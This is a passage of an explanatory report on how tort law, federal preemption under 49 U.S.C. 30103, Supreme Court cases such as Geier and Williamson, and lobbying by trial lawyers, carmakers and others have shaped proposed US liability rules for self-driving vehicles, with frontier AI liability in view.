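# How lobbying shaped liability rules for self-driving vehicles, and what it suggests for frontier AI

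## How carmakers are held liable for crashes, and where federal law comes in

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck that can do all of the driving itself, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Several companies, including Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, now run them on American streets. These vehicles sometimes hit people, and who then pays depends mostly on state rules that judges and legislators wrote with human drivers in mind. Since 2017, members of Congress have introduced bills that would give federal law a larger role. Trial lawyers, carmakers, technology firms, insurers, safety groups, unions and state officials have all lobbied over the bills' terms. Legislators who want liability rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face some of the same choices.

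The bills presuppose existing tort law. Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to another, and the injured person enforces it by suing. Most US tort law is common law, which judges have developed case by case. Each state has its own version, but the versions are much alike on the points that matter here.

### One ordinary crash

Suppose a bakery's delivery driver glances at his phone, runs a red light and hits the side of a sedan. The sedan's driver breaks her pelvis and misses four months of work.

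Her simplest claim is against the van driver for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. She has to prove that he owed her a duty of care (every driver owes one to other road users), that he fell short of it, that his lapse caused her injury, and the amount of her losses. A jury would compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful driver, and he has little defense if he was looking at his phone. A police report and one witness may be enough evidence. Insurers settle most such claims before they reach a jury.

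But the driver may have little money and a small insurance policy. Many states require as little as $25,000 of coverage for one injured person, which would not pay for pelvic surgery. So her lawyer will also sue the bakery. An employer must pay for an employee's negligence on the job, even if it hired and trained him carefully. This is called vicarious liability, which means being liable for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to that person. She need not show that the bakery did anything wrong, although she may have a separate negligence claim if, say, it skipped the van's brake service.

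If the driver had seen the light and braked but the brakes had failed, or if the injured person's own side airbag had not opened when it should have, the injured person would have a claim in product liability, which is the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product. If a single unit left the factory with a bad part, the maker generally has to pay however careful it was. If the complaint is about the design, which every unit shares, courts in most states want proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or lessened the harm, and some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. In design cases, plaintiffs often claim both that the designers were negligent and that the product was defective. Either way, the plaintiff usually needs engineers as expert witnesses,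 and their fees can be far higher than the cost of a police report.

### The same crash with no one driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives, with at most some help from the vehicle in steering and controlling speed. At Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system does all the driving. At Level 3 a human must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no human within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

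If a Level 4 system had been driving the bakery's van and its software had misread the red light, the injured woman would have no negligence claim against a driver. She would also lose the vicarious claim against the bakery that rested on the driver's negligence. She could still look for other human carelessness, such as a mechanic who left a camera dirty or a dispatcher who sent the van out in weather its system could not handle. Failing that, she would be left with a claim about the design of the software, which would require experts who can read driving logs and code rather than a single witness.

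How much worse off she is depends on the size of her claim. If she has a broken pelvis, a lawyer may well cover the cost of experts, and the defendant is now a company that has recordings of the crash and far more money than a delivery driver. If she has a sore neck and a dented door, the experts could cost more than the case is worth.

The change is larger for carmakers. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on the subject, said in February 2026 that human error is responsible for most crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). If so, drivers and their insurers now pay most of the cost of crashes, and product liability is a small part of crash law. Without human drivers, much of whatever cost remained would shift to the companies that build and run the vehicles. Supporters of automation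 expect fewer crashes and therefore a lower total cost, but carmakers would pay a larger share of it.

### Washington regulates the vehicle, the states regulate the driver

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes the federal motor vehicle safety standards. These are binding rules for how vehicles and their parts must perform, such as brakes, windshield mountings, seatbelts and airbags. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards and don't need government approval before selling a new model. NHTSA tests samples afterwards, investigates complaints and can order a recall.

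Some of the standards assume a human is at the controls, so a maker that wants to leave out the steering wheel or pedals may need a temporary exemption. Zoox received one in the summer of 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process, and by September NHTSA was investigating, according to Techdirt, a technology news site.

The states handle nearly everything else. They license drivers, write the traffic code, decide how much insurance a vehicle must carry, and make the injury law that the woman in the sedan relies on. In an ordinary negligence case, according to a National Academies text on aviation law, state law determines whether the defendant owed a duty and what care it required. In aircraft accidents, by contrast, the text notes that many federal rules bind the participants, and a court must first work out how much room those rules leave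 for state law. Heavy trucks fall in between. A separate federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, regulates how trucking companies and their drivers operate, while NHTSA remains responsible for the vehicle standards.

This division worked because the car and the driver were separate. When software drives, stopping at a red light is both driving, which the states have regulated, and vehicle performance, which NHTSA has regulated. The federal standards contain no driving test. As of July 2026, the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

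### The two halves of 49 U.S.C. 30103

Two provisions of the 1966 Act, now in section 30103 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, govern how the federal standards affect state law. Almost every argument over the self-driving bills starts from them.

Subsection (b) is a preemption clause, which means it displaces state law. Once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard on "the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. If NHTSA has set a stopping distance for cars, a state may enforce the same distance but may not demand a shorter one. A state may, however, set a higher standard for vehicles it buys for its own use.

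Subsection (b) takes effect only where a federal standard exists. NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated system must drive, so the subsection currently does little to stop a state from setting one. That would change as soon as NHTSA issued its own. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, the main House bill, would add sections on standards for automated driving systems to the same chapter of the Code (Chemical Facility Security News, *Review*, 2026). Subsection (b) would then apply to those standards as it does to the ones for brakes, whatever else the bill provided.

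Subsection (e) is a savings clause, which states what the federal act leaves in place. Under it, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," so a carmaker cannot end a lawsuit just by proving that its car met every federal rule. In most states, the carmaker may still tell the jury that it complied, and the jury may give that some weight.

The two provisions seem to conflict. A jury that finds a car defective because it lacked some device in effect requires every carmaker to install it. If that requirement counts as a state "standard", subsection (b) preempts the verdict and subsection (e) preserves almost nothing. If subsection (e) instead protects every verdict, a jury could hold a carmaker liable for doing exactly what NHTSA told it to do. The Supreme Court has addressed this problem twice, both times in cases about Standard 208, the federal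 rule on protecting occupants in a crash.

### Geier v. American Honda (2000)

In 1992 Alexis Geier was seriously injured when she drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. She had buckled her lap and shoulder belts, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia law, claiming that the company had designed the car negligently and defectively by leaving out a driver's airbag. Honda had complied with Standard 208, which at the time required makers to put "passive restraints" in some of their 1987 cars and let them choose which kind. Passive restraints are devices, such as airbags or automatic belts, that work without any action by the occupant.

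Courts had disagreed for years about whether to allow such suits. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, lists decisions from New York, Ohio, Arizona, Indiana and New Hampshire that allowed them, while every federal appeals court to consider the question had blocked them.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five of the nine justices, read subsection (b) narrowly, as covering state statutes and regulations but not jury verdicts, because a wider reading would have left the savings clause with little or nothing to save. He read the savings clause narrowly too, as removing only the defence that complying with a federal standard automatically ends the case. It does not protect a lawsuit that actually conflicts with a federal regulation, because under the Constitution federal law prevails over state law in a true conflict. Such a conflict arises when nobody could obey both, as when a jury holds a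 maker liable for mounting a windshield in the way a federal standard requires, or when state law is an obstacle to what the federal rule is meant to achieve.

The Court decided Geier's case under the obstacle test. In 1984 the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen not to require airbags in every car. In the 1970s it had relied on the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the occupants had buckled up, and drivers hated it so much that Congress stopped the department from relying on it. The department feared a similar backlash against airbags. They were expensive, owners might not replace them after a crash, and they could injure a child sitting out of position. It therefore wanted a mix of devices, phased in from 10 per cent of each maker's new cars, so that it could compare them and makers could develop better and cheaper ones. A legal duty to install airbags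 in cars like Geier's would have stood in the way of both the mix and the gradual start, so her claim failed.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Standard 208 set a minimum, so installing more airbags sooner could only help. The dissenters would also have placed a special burden on any company that claimed this kind of conflict, which the majority refused to do.

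### Williamson v. Mazda (2011)

Eleven years later the Court considered nearly the same question, in a case that arose from a 2002 crash. Another vehicle struck the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. Thanh Williamson, in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt, died. The family sued in California, claiming that Mazda should have fitted a shoulder belt in that seat. The 1989 version of Standard 208 let carmakers choose either type of belt for that position. The California courts relied on *Geier* to dismiss the suit, reasoning that a verdict for the family would take away a choice that federal law had given carmakers.

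In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), all eight justices who took part agreed that the suit could proceed. Breyer, writing for the Court again, accepted that a verdict would restrict Mazda's choice of seat belt, but he found that regulators had allowed that choice for a different reason than in the earlier case. By 1989 they believed that shoulder belts were safer and that passengers would accept them, and they did not want a mix of devices. They left the choice open mainly because they thought the benefit of shoulder belts in those seats did not justify the cost. Breyer pointed out that most federal safety rules involve a similar judgment about cost. If that were enough to block lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum, which Congress could hardly have intended when it wrote the savings clause.

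The two cases differ in whether preserving the maker's choice was a significant objective of the federal rule. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor stated a stricter condition, that a court should block a suit only where the agency had a goal that depended on makers having the options. To identify the rule's objectives, the Court looked at the rule's history, the agency's explanation when it issued the rule, and the position the government's lawyers took in the case. Those lawyers told the Court in 2000 that a suit like Geier's would obstruct federal policy, and in 2011 that the Williamsons' suit would not.

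Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but made a strong argument against the method. The text of Standard 208 does not distinguish the airbag choice from the seatbelt choice, so a carmaker or an injured person has to dig through decades-old agency papers to learn whether a lawsuit is possible. Thomas called this "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. He thought the savings clause settled the matter by itself.

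Under these two decisions, whether state lawsuits over self-driving vehicles can proceed depends heavily on what NHTSA does. Without a federal standard for automated driving, there is no federal objective for a lawsuit to obstruct, so a claim that a driving system should have been safer can normally proceed under state law. A future standard might let each maker prove safety in its own way. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that a House highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would take that approach for trucks. Makers would have to show through a "safety case", a documented argument backed by evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a human-driven vehicle. A company sued by a crash victim could then argue that regulators had meant to keep its design choices open, as in *Geier*. The victim's lawyers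 would cite *Williamson* in response, and much would depend on the reasons the agency had given for its standard. That uncertainty helps explain why both sides want Congress to add its own wording.

### The federal bills since 2017

The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley.

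- 6 September 2017: the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388) by voice vote. The Senate never voted on it.
- 4 October 2017: the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate's counterpart, the AV START Act (S. 1885). The full Senate did not vote on that either, and both bills lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2019.
- September 2020: Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 8350), which lapsed a few months later.
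- 2021: Latta introduced another version (H.R. 3711). The House took no action on it, Chemical Facility Security News found.
- 5 February 2026: Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), which would establish safety standards, preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow vehicles without steering wheels. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee advanced it on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, a count that Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. In June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on it.
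- 21 May 2026: the same committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) by 48 votes to 1, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). The bill had no major provisions on autonomous vehicles, Peters and colleagues note.
- 22 May 2026: the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), the five-year highway bill with the autonomous truck rules, by 62 votes to 2. By 6 November the full House had neither debated it nor voted on it, wrote Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.
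- July 2026: Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters say it would set national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026).
- 1 September 2026: Congress cleared a stopgap that extends the existing highway law to 11 December 2026, as APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) reported. APTA is the public transit industry's association. Any of the 2026 bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

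## Working out what each group gains or loses from a liability rule

Any wording that Congress adds to the 1966 Act will change which lawsuits people file and who pays for them. A drafter can predict much of the lobbying from how lawsuits affect each group's income, costs or authority. The first group to consider is injured people's lawyers, because few crash victims get far in court without one.

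### What a case is worth to a lawyer

People hurt in car crashes usually hire a lawyer on a contingency fee, as law scholars explained in The Sacramento Bee's *Uber's fight to lock poor plaintiffs out of the courthouse* (2025). The client pays nothing up front, and the lawyer takes a share of any recovery, often a third. The lawyer usually advances the cost of experts as well. After a win, that money comes back out of the client's share. After a loss, the lawyer never sees it again. So before taking a case the lawyer has to estimate:

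expected return = p × fee − (1 − p) × costs

Here p is the chance of winning. Suppose the woman hit by the bakery's driverless van has $900,000 in damages, and someone in a similar crash has a sore neck and $60,000 in damages. The figures below are illustrative.

| Claim | Damages | Chance of winning | Expert costs | Expected return, one-third fee | Expected return, 25% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
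| Software defect | $900,000 | 50% | $250,000 | $25,000 | −$12,500 |
| Careless driving | $900,000 | 60% | $40,000 | $164,000 | $119,000 |
| Software defect | $60,000 | 50% | $250,000 | −$115,000 | −$117,500 |
| Careless driving | $60,000 | 60% | $40,000 | −$4,000 | −$7,000 |

In the first row, the lawyer has a 50 per cent chance of earning $300,000, a third of the $900,000, and a 50 per cent chance of losing $250,000. These are worth $150,000 and $125,000 on average, so the expected gain is $25,000. That is poor pay for a case that may take years, since the formula ignores the lawyer's own hours. The defect claim for the sore neck loses $115,000 on average, so no one brings it. The careless-driving claim for the same injury loses a little, but only because $40,000 is a lot to spend on it. With just a police report and one witness, costing perhaps $5,000, the lawyer would expect to make $10,000.

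The formula also gives the smallest case worth taking. With a one-third fee, the lawyer breaks even when damages equal 3 × costs × (1 − p) ÷ p, which is $750,000 for the defect claim and $80,000 for the careless-driving claim. This is a simplification, since most real cases settle. Expert work on one version of the software can also serve later plaintiffs, so the threshold should fall if many people are hurt in the same way.

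The last column of the table resembles a real proposal. Uber sponsored a California ballot initiative that would have required crash victims to keep at least 75 per cent of their recovery, which the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, described as an effective 25 per cent cap on fees. *Transportation issues take center stage in Washington* (Lipsen, 2026) described the cap as covering litigation costs too. On that reading, a lawyer who spent $250,000 to win the $900,000 defect case would collect $225,000 and lose $25,000. Uber said the measure would protect victims from "attorney self-dealing". A cap would help clients whose cases lawyers would still take. The woman with the careless-driving claim would keep at least $675,000, where she now keeps about $600,000 before costs. The trial lawyers answered that a cap would make small or difficult cases lose money, according to a news article on the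 California State Senate website.

Linda Lipsen runs the American Association for Justice (AAJ), the main US lobby for plaintiffs' trial lawyers. In the same January 2026 article, she listed four things AAJ wants from any self-driving bill, and each changes a term in the formula.

- A specific entity must take responsibility for safe driving and for obeying the rules of the road. The victim could then argue that the van ran a red light, without having to prove a flaw in its code. In the example, that is worth $139,000 a case to the lawyer.
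- The bill must preserve legal rights and traffic laws. If federal law displaces the claim, p is zero.
- The public must have access to vehicle safety information. If crash data cut the expert bill from $250,000 to $100,000, the expected return on the large defect claim would rise to $100,000 and the break-even case would shrink to $300,000.
- The bill must prohibit forced arbitration clauses, which are contract terms that send a dispute to a private arbitrator. Without a ban, the size of the award would depend on the arbitrator and no jury would hear the case.

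A contingency lawyer is paid only if the client recovers money, so a rule that makes cases worth bringing helps both. AAJ's list would look much the same if its members cared only about victims, so the match does not prove that AAJ cares mainly about fees. Lawyers' and clients' interests conflict over the size of the lawyer's share, and AAJ opposed the cap on that share.

### What the other groups have at stake

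A carmaker that avoids a lawsuit saves the payout and legal fees and keeps its design documents private. Carmakers seldom make that argument in public. Honda praised the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 for establishing "a single national standard", according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). In its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited its own study to say that self-driving cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year, and complained of a patchwork of laws in 34 states, but did not mention lawsuits. Yet the preemption and savings clauses matter most to carmakers and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, because they determine whether a carmaker can end a case early. Carmakers that sell partly automated cars also have a stake in how a bill distinguishes human drivers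 from automated ones, because at Level 2 the human is still the driver and usually the first to be sued.

Waymo is in a different position because it runs the driving system and sells the rides. It will be a defendant under almost any rule, and its more pressing problem is permission to operate. In Washington, D.C., council members put off approving robotaxis until the city finished a study due in the fall of 2022. By February 2026 the study was still unfinished, and Waymo had hired two local lobbying firms at $10,000 a month each, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A federal law that overrode such delays would help Waymo a great deal even if it did nothing to limit injury lawsuits. Self-driving firms may therefore be more willing than carmakers to give up liability protection in exchange for preemption of state permits. Tesla has both interests, since it sells cars to the public and also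 runs robotaxis. Its public statement on the bill, which Briceno quoted, was about a clear national framework and American manufacturing.

Car insurers have interests on both sides. An insurer pays its own customer after a crash and can then sue whoever caused it, so it gains if makers are easy to sue. It can also afford claims that a lone victim can't. If one software fault caused 50 crashes at $60,000 each, the insurer could spend $250,000 on experts to recover $3 million, so it has good reason to lobby for access to crash data. But insurers also pay when people sue their customers, and in those cases they want smaller awards. In New York in early 2026, major insurers sided with Uber against the trial lawyers over Governor Kathy Hochul's plan to cap some crash payouts, according to New York Focus' *Uber Pours $3M Into New Election Spending Group Poised to Back Hochul* (2026).

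Safety and consumer groups earn nothing from a claim, but they value lawsuits because lawsuits bring out internal documents and punish companies for defects that NHTSA has missed. Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee in January that access to the courts was the "final consumer protection backstop". He objected most to the draft bill's preemption clause, which he said would take effect once a company had written its own safety case, even with no federal standard in place. He also thought the savings clause was too vague to protect negligence and product liability claims. Most of these positions also serve AAJ's interests. The two could disagree about Brooks's request for binding federal standards, since a detailed standard may make vehicles safer but also give defendants the kind of preemption argument that Honda won with in *Geier*.

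The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, have jobs at stake and want a person in the cab. Two California bills, AB 316 and AB 2286, would have required one in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Uber opposed both bills, according to a CalMatters database of positions on state bills. In Congress, H.R. 4661 would override state laws that require drivers in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026), so the union has most reason to fight its preemption clause. Liability matters to the Teamsters indirectly, because the more a trucking company must pay when a driverless truck crashes, the less it saves by removing the driver.

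Trucking companies already pay for their drivers' negligence, and the industry wants to limit that liability whether or not trucks are automated. Lipsen described two House bills. H.R. 5337 would protect the brokers and shippers who hire a trucking company if they met a set standard of care, which AAJ considers far too low. H.R. 5268 would move truck-crash cases from state to federal court. Driverless trucks add a dispute over who pays for crashes, because the trucking company would like the maker of the driving system to pay and the maker would like the truck's owner to pay. The two industries can therefore both want fewer claims and still disagree about whom a bill should name as responsible.

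Ride-hailing companies want to avoid paying for the wrongs of their drivers. In a 2026 message reproduced by the journalist Phoebe Wall Howard, Uber sought its riders' support for "vicarious liability protection" in the federal transportation bill (Howard, in *Warning*). Uber also tied its chief legal officer's pay partly to "combatting legal system abuse through tort reform", according to its 2026 disclosure to shareholders, as quoted in an opinion article by Jamie Court and Will Pletcher, two officers of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Such disclosures are useful evidence of a company's interests because the company has legal reasons to describe its pay rules accurately.

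Car dealers depend on state franchise laws, many of which stop carmakers from selling directly to the public. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet does not need a dealer. In many states, a person injured by a defective car can also sue the dealer that sold it. Dealers most need the preemption clause to exempt state laws on vehicle sales, and Brooks listed the regulation of dealers among the state powers that the January draft threatened.

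Governors and cities are rarely parties to crash lawsuits. They want to keep their authority over matters such as traffic law, licensing, registration and insurance, and Brooks thought the draft would weaken it in all of these areas. They don't necessarily side with trial lawyers, since a governor whose voters complain about insurance premiums can oppose federal preemption and still support caps on what crash victims collect.

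*Lawyers, Lawsuits, and Legal Rights* (2002), by the political scientist Thomas Burke, offers a reason why interests divide this way. Burke argues that American legislators often rely on private lawsuits to carry out policy because lawsuits cost the treasury little and need no new agency. He distinguishes reforms that discourage lawsuits, such as fee caps, from reforms that replace them with another way of paying victims. Replacement has a mixed record. Congress created a compensation fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, but California never adopted no-fault car insurance, under which each person's own insurer pays regardless of blame. Most of the disputed clauses in the self-driving bills either discourage or protect lawsuits, which sets people who bring claims against people who defend them. A fund paid for by makers would give insurers, carmakers and trial lawyers quite different reasons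 to support or oppose a bill.

### What the groups spend

Organizations that lobby Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports estimating what they spent. General Motors reported nearly $11.4 million for the first quarter of 2026, its highest quarterly total, according to NOTUS's *General Motors Posts Record Lobbying Spending in Early 2026* (2026). Only three trade associations spent more. Figures for Waymo and Tesla come from Legilist, a website that republishes the reports.

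| Company | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | about $8.2 million | nearly $11.4 million | NOTUS |
| Stellantis | nearly $1.1 million | just over $1 million | NOTUS |
| Ford | about $967,000 | about $696,000 | NOTUS |
| Waymo | $520,000 | $930,000 | Legilist |
| Tesla | $240,000 | $760,000 | Legilist |

The two self-driving firms, Waymo and Tesla, spend much less on lobbying than General Motors, but their spending has grown faster. Waymo's rose from $1.74 million in 2024 to $2.22 million in 2025, while Tesla's, according to Legilist, rose from $750,000 to $1.57 million. Uber spent $3.38 million in 2025, according to figures Howard cited from the research group OpenSecrets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation lobbies on electric-vehicle incentives and AM radio requirements as well as self-driving technology, according to Legis1, a news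 service that covers lobbying reports.

The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026) reported spending $1.48 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than either Waymo or Tesla but less than the two combined. Only part of that was for vehicle issues, because the filing covers at least a dozen subject areas, among them asbestos, pesticides, college sports and liability for artificial intelligence. Its automotive entry names the SELF DRIVE Act, forced arbitration and the Graves Amendment, a federal law that protects vehicle rental companies from liability for their customers' crashes.

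AAJ also has a political action committee, which collects donations from members and passes them to candidates. It raised $4.80 million and spent $4.89 million, including loan repayments, in the 2023–24 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *American Association For Justice Political Action Committee (Aaj Pac)*. AAJ's own *AAJ PAC* page puts the committee's contributions at over $5.5 million per cycle, more than its total spending in 2023–24. The committee describes itself as bipartisan, but the National Review, a conservative magazine, cited OpenSecrets data from before the 2024 election was over showing that it had given almost $1.7 million to federal candidates, 97 per cent of it to Democrats.

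Most of the money in the fight over crash lawsuits goes into state politics and doesn't appear in federal records. Uber set aside $78 million for its California fee-cap campaign, and the state's trial lawyers raised about $77 million for a rival initiative, according to CalMatters (2026). Uber's $78 million was about 23 times what it reported for federal lobbying in 2025. Uber also put $3 million into a new election group in New York. In Nevada, where Uber had backed another fee cap, the trial lawyers' association gave more than $320,000 directly to state legislators in the 2024 cycle, more than any other donor, The Nevada Independent found.

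### What the records leave out

Federal lobbying reports give only one spending total for each filer. Tesla's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists the SELF DRIVE Act along with eight other subject areas, including taxes, trade and solar permits, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $760,000 went to the bill. The reports also don't show which side the filer took. Uber's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July, lists the BUILD America 250 Act and "issues related to auto insurance and litigation" but includes no specific clause or position.

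Some filers write even less. Waymo's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists only topics such as "autonomous vehicle safety" and names no bill. Waymo's outside lobbying firm, Holland & Knight, named H.R. 7390 in its report, according to Congress.wiki's *Issue Code*, so a search for the bill number would find the firm's filing but miss Waymo's. Legis1 (2026) found that the rental company Enterprise Mobility reported $110,000 for the second quarter of 2026 and left the issues field blank.

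Totals can mislead in other ways. NOTUS notes that they exclude campaign donations and state or grassroots lobbying but include payments to trade associations. Adding General Motors' total to those of its trade associations may therefore count some dollars twice. Filers also choose among three accounting methods, so two companies with the same activity may report different sums. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) analyzes five years of these records. Public Citizen is a consumer group that wants stricter AI regulation, and its analysis is a poor guide to the fight over vehicle liability because it counts lobbying on artificial intelligence, data centers and self-driving vehicles together.

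### Testing a claim that a group got its way

In December 2018 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, blamed trial lawyers for stalling the AV START Act, the Senate's 2017 self-driving bill. Its *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* argues that Democrats relied on the association's money and would not oppose it before the midterm elections. In July 2026, Carney's *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* made a similar charge about current policy. Each of these arguments combines several claims that a reader can check separately.

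Researchers can start by comparing a bill's wording before and after the letter or testimony in which a group made its demand. By this test, AAJ had influence in 2018. The think tank reports that AAJ demanded a ban on arbitration clauses, and the committee staff's December draft contained one. AAJ still opposed the revised bill, so the change was not enough to win its support. The think tank also says that AAJ took up the arbitration demand after it lost a Supreme Court case on employment contracts in May 2018. An earlier AAJ letter making the same demand would undercut that account. Researchers can make the same comparison for 2026, because Brooks testified on a discussion draft on 13 January and Representative Latta introduced the bill on 5 February.

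Votes are harder to use as evidence. The AV START Act got no further than a committee vote in October 2017. That vote was unanimous, which fits the think tank's account only if AAJ had not yet pressed Democrats hard. The House subcommittee's 12–11 vote in February 2026 is not much better. Nearly all of AAJ's money goes to Democrats, so a Democrat who votes its way may be following the money, the party or a sincere view about lawsuits. The useful cases are members with conflicting ties, such as Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, the carmakers' home state. She announced the January draft jointly with Latta.

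Political scientists have reason to doubt that money simply buys votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists mostly supply research and drafting help to legislators who already agree with them. If so, AAJ would affect how much time its allies spend on a clause and how well they draft it, which vote counts wouldn't measure. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Existing policy usually survived. AAJ starts with that advantage because it wants to keep existing injury law, so a bill's failure is weak evidence of AAJ's power.

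Attributing the Senate bill's failure to AAJ's opposition also requires checking whether the bill would have failed without it. In 2018 safety groups and state officials had their own objections to the bill, an Uber test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, that March, and the Senate had little floor time left.

The California fight meets these tests more clearly than anything in Congress. Uber's initiative would have capped lawyers' fees and limited medical recoveries for crash victims generally. The trial lawyers then qualified a measure that threatened Uber with more liability for sexual misconduct. On 18 June 2026 the two sides announced a deal to drop both initiatives, and legislators passed a bill that reflected it. CalMatters reported that the bill has no fee cap, applies only to crashes in ride-hailing vehicles, and limits medical recoveries where treatment was provided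 on credit against the lawsuit. Uber also accepted stricter background checks for drivers. The California Secretary of State (2026) announced the withdrawal of Uber's measure on 25 June. The final wording was a long way from Uber's original position. Even here there is another possible cause, because state leaders push for such deals every election year to keep expensive fights off the ballot. That may explain why the two sides settled, but not why the fee cap was dropped.

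## Writing the preemption clause and the savings clause

The main federal self-driving bills since 2017 would all amend section 30103, which contains the 1966 Act's preemption and savings clauses. The bills' drafters had to decide which state laws to displace and which lawsuits to leave alone. Those decisions are hard to separate because the lawsuits rest on state law, so a clause aimed at state regulators can also block crash victims' lawsuits.

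### When a verdict counts as state law

A preemption clause forbids states to have certain kinds of law, which the drafter identifies with a few nouns. Courts must then decide whether those nouns cover a jury's finding that a product should have been safer. The Supreme Court has reached different answers for different nouns.

- *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002): a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard, and her husband sued the engine maker for leaving off a guard. The federal boating statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that differed from the federal rules. The Court held that these words mean rules that a legislature or agency enacts, and it let the suit proceed.
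- *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008): a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The medical device statute barred state "requirements" that differed from the federal ones. The Court held that a common-law duty is a requirement, and the patient lost.
- *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014): an airline expelled a customer from its frequent-flyer program. The airline statute covered any "provision having the force and effect of law", and the Court held that common-law rules fall within that phrase.

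A savings clause can change how a court reads the preemption clause. In *Geier*, Breyer read the word "standard" narrowly so that the savings clause, subsection (e), would have an effect. Drafters who want lawsuits to survive can use narrow terms in the preemption clause, write a strong savings clause, or do both.

### The House and Senate bills of 2017

H.R. 3388, which the House passed in September 2017, would have barred any state "law or regulation" on the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles unless it was identical to a federal standard. NHTSA had no standards for automated driving, so states could not have set their own rules on how the systems performed. The bill would have let states keep powers such as licensing, registration, insurance, crash investigation and traffic law, as long as they did not use them to restrict vehicle design unreasonably.

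The House bill relied on the sentence already in subsection (e) to address lawsuits. *Strengthening Federal AV Car Bills*, a critique by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes limits on lawsuits, quotes that sentence and urges the House to adopt the Senate's fuller wording.

The Senate's bill, S. 1885, had a different design. The version that the Commerce Committee reported, set out in Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018), barred any state "law, rule, or standard" regulating the design, construction or performance of an automated vehicle, but only on the subjects that makers had to cover in a safety evaluation report. The bar applied to each subject only until NHTSA issued a standard on the same aspect of performance, when the ordinary preemption clause would take over.

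The Senate's savings clause covered liability at common law and under state statutes that authorize "a civil remedy for damages". The reference to statutes matters because in nearly every state, a family whose relative dies in a crash sues under a wrongful death statute, since the old common law gave them no claim. New Jersey and Ohio, among others, have also written most of their product liability law into statutes. A savings clause that covered only the common law might protect an injured pedestrian's claim but leave the family of a pedestrian who was killed to argue that theirs was also protected.

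### How "subject to" weakened the Senate's savings clause

The Senate's savings clause opened with "Subject to subsection (b)(3)(A)", and that subsection was the new preemption clause. In legal drafting, "subject to" means that the provision named after it prevails if the two conflict. Suppose a crash victim claims that an automated car should have braked sooner. A court could read the preemption clause in two ways.

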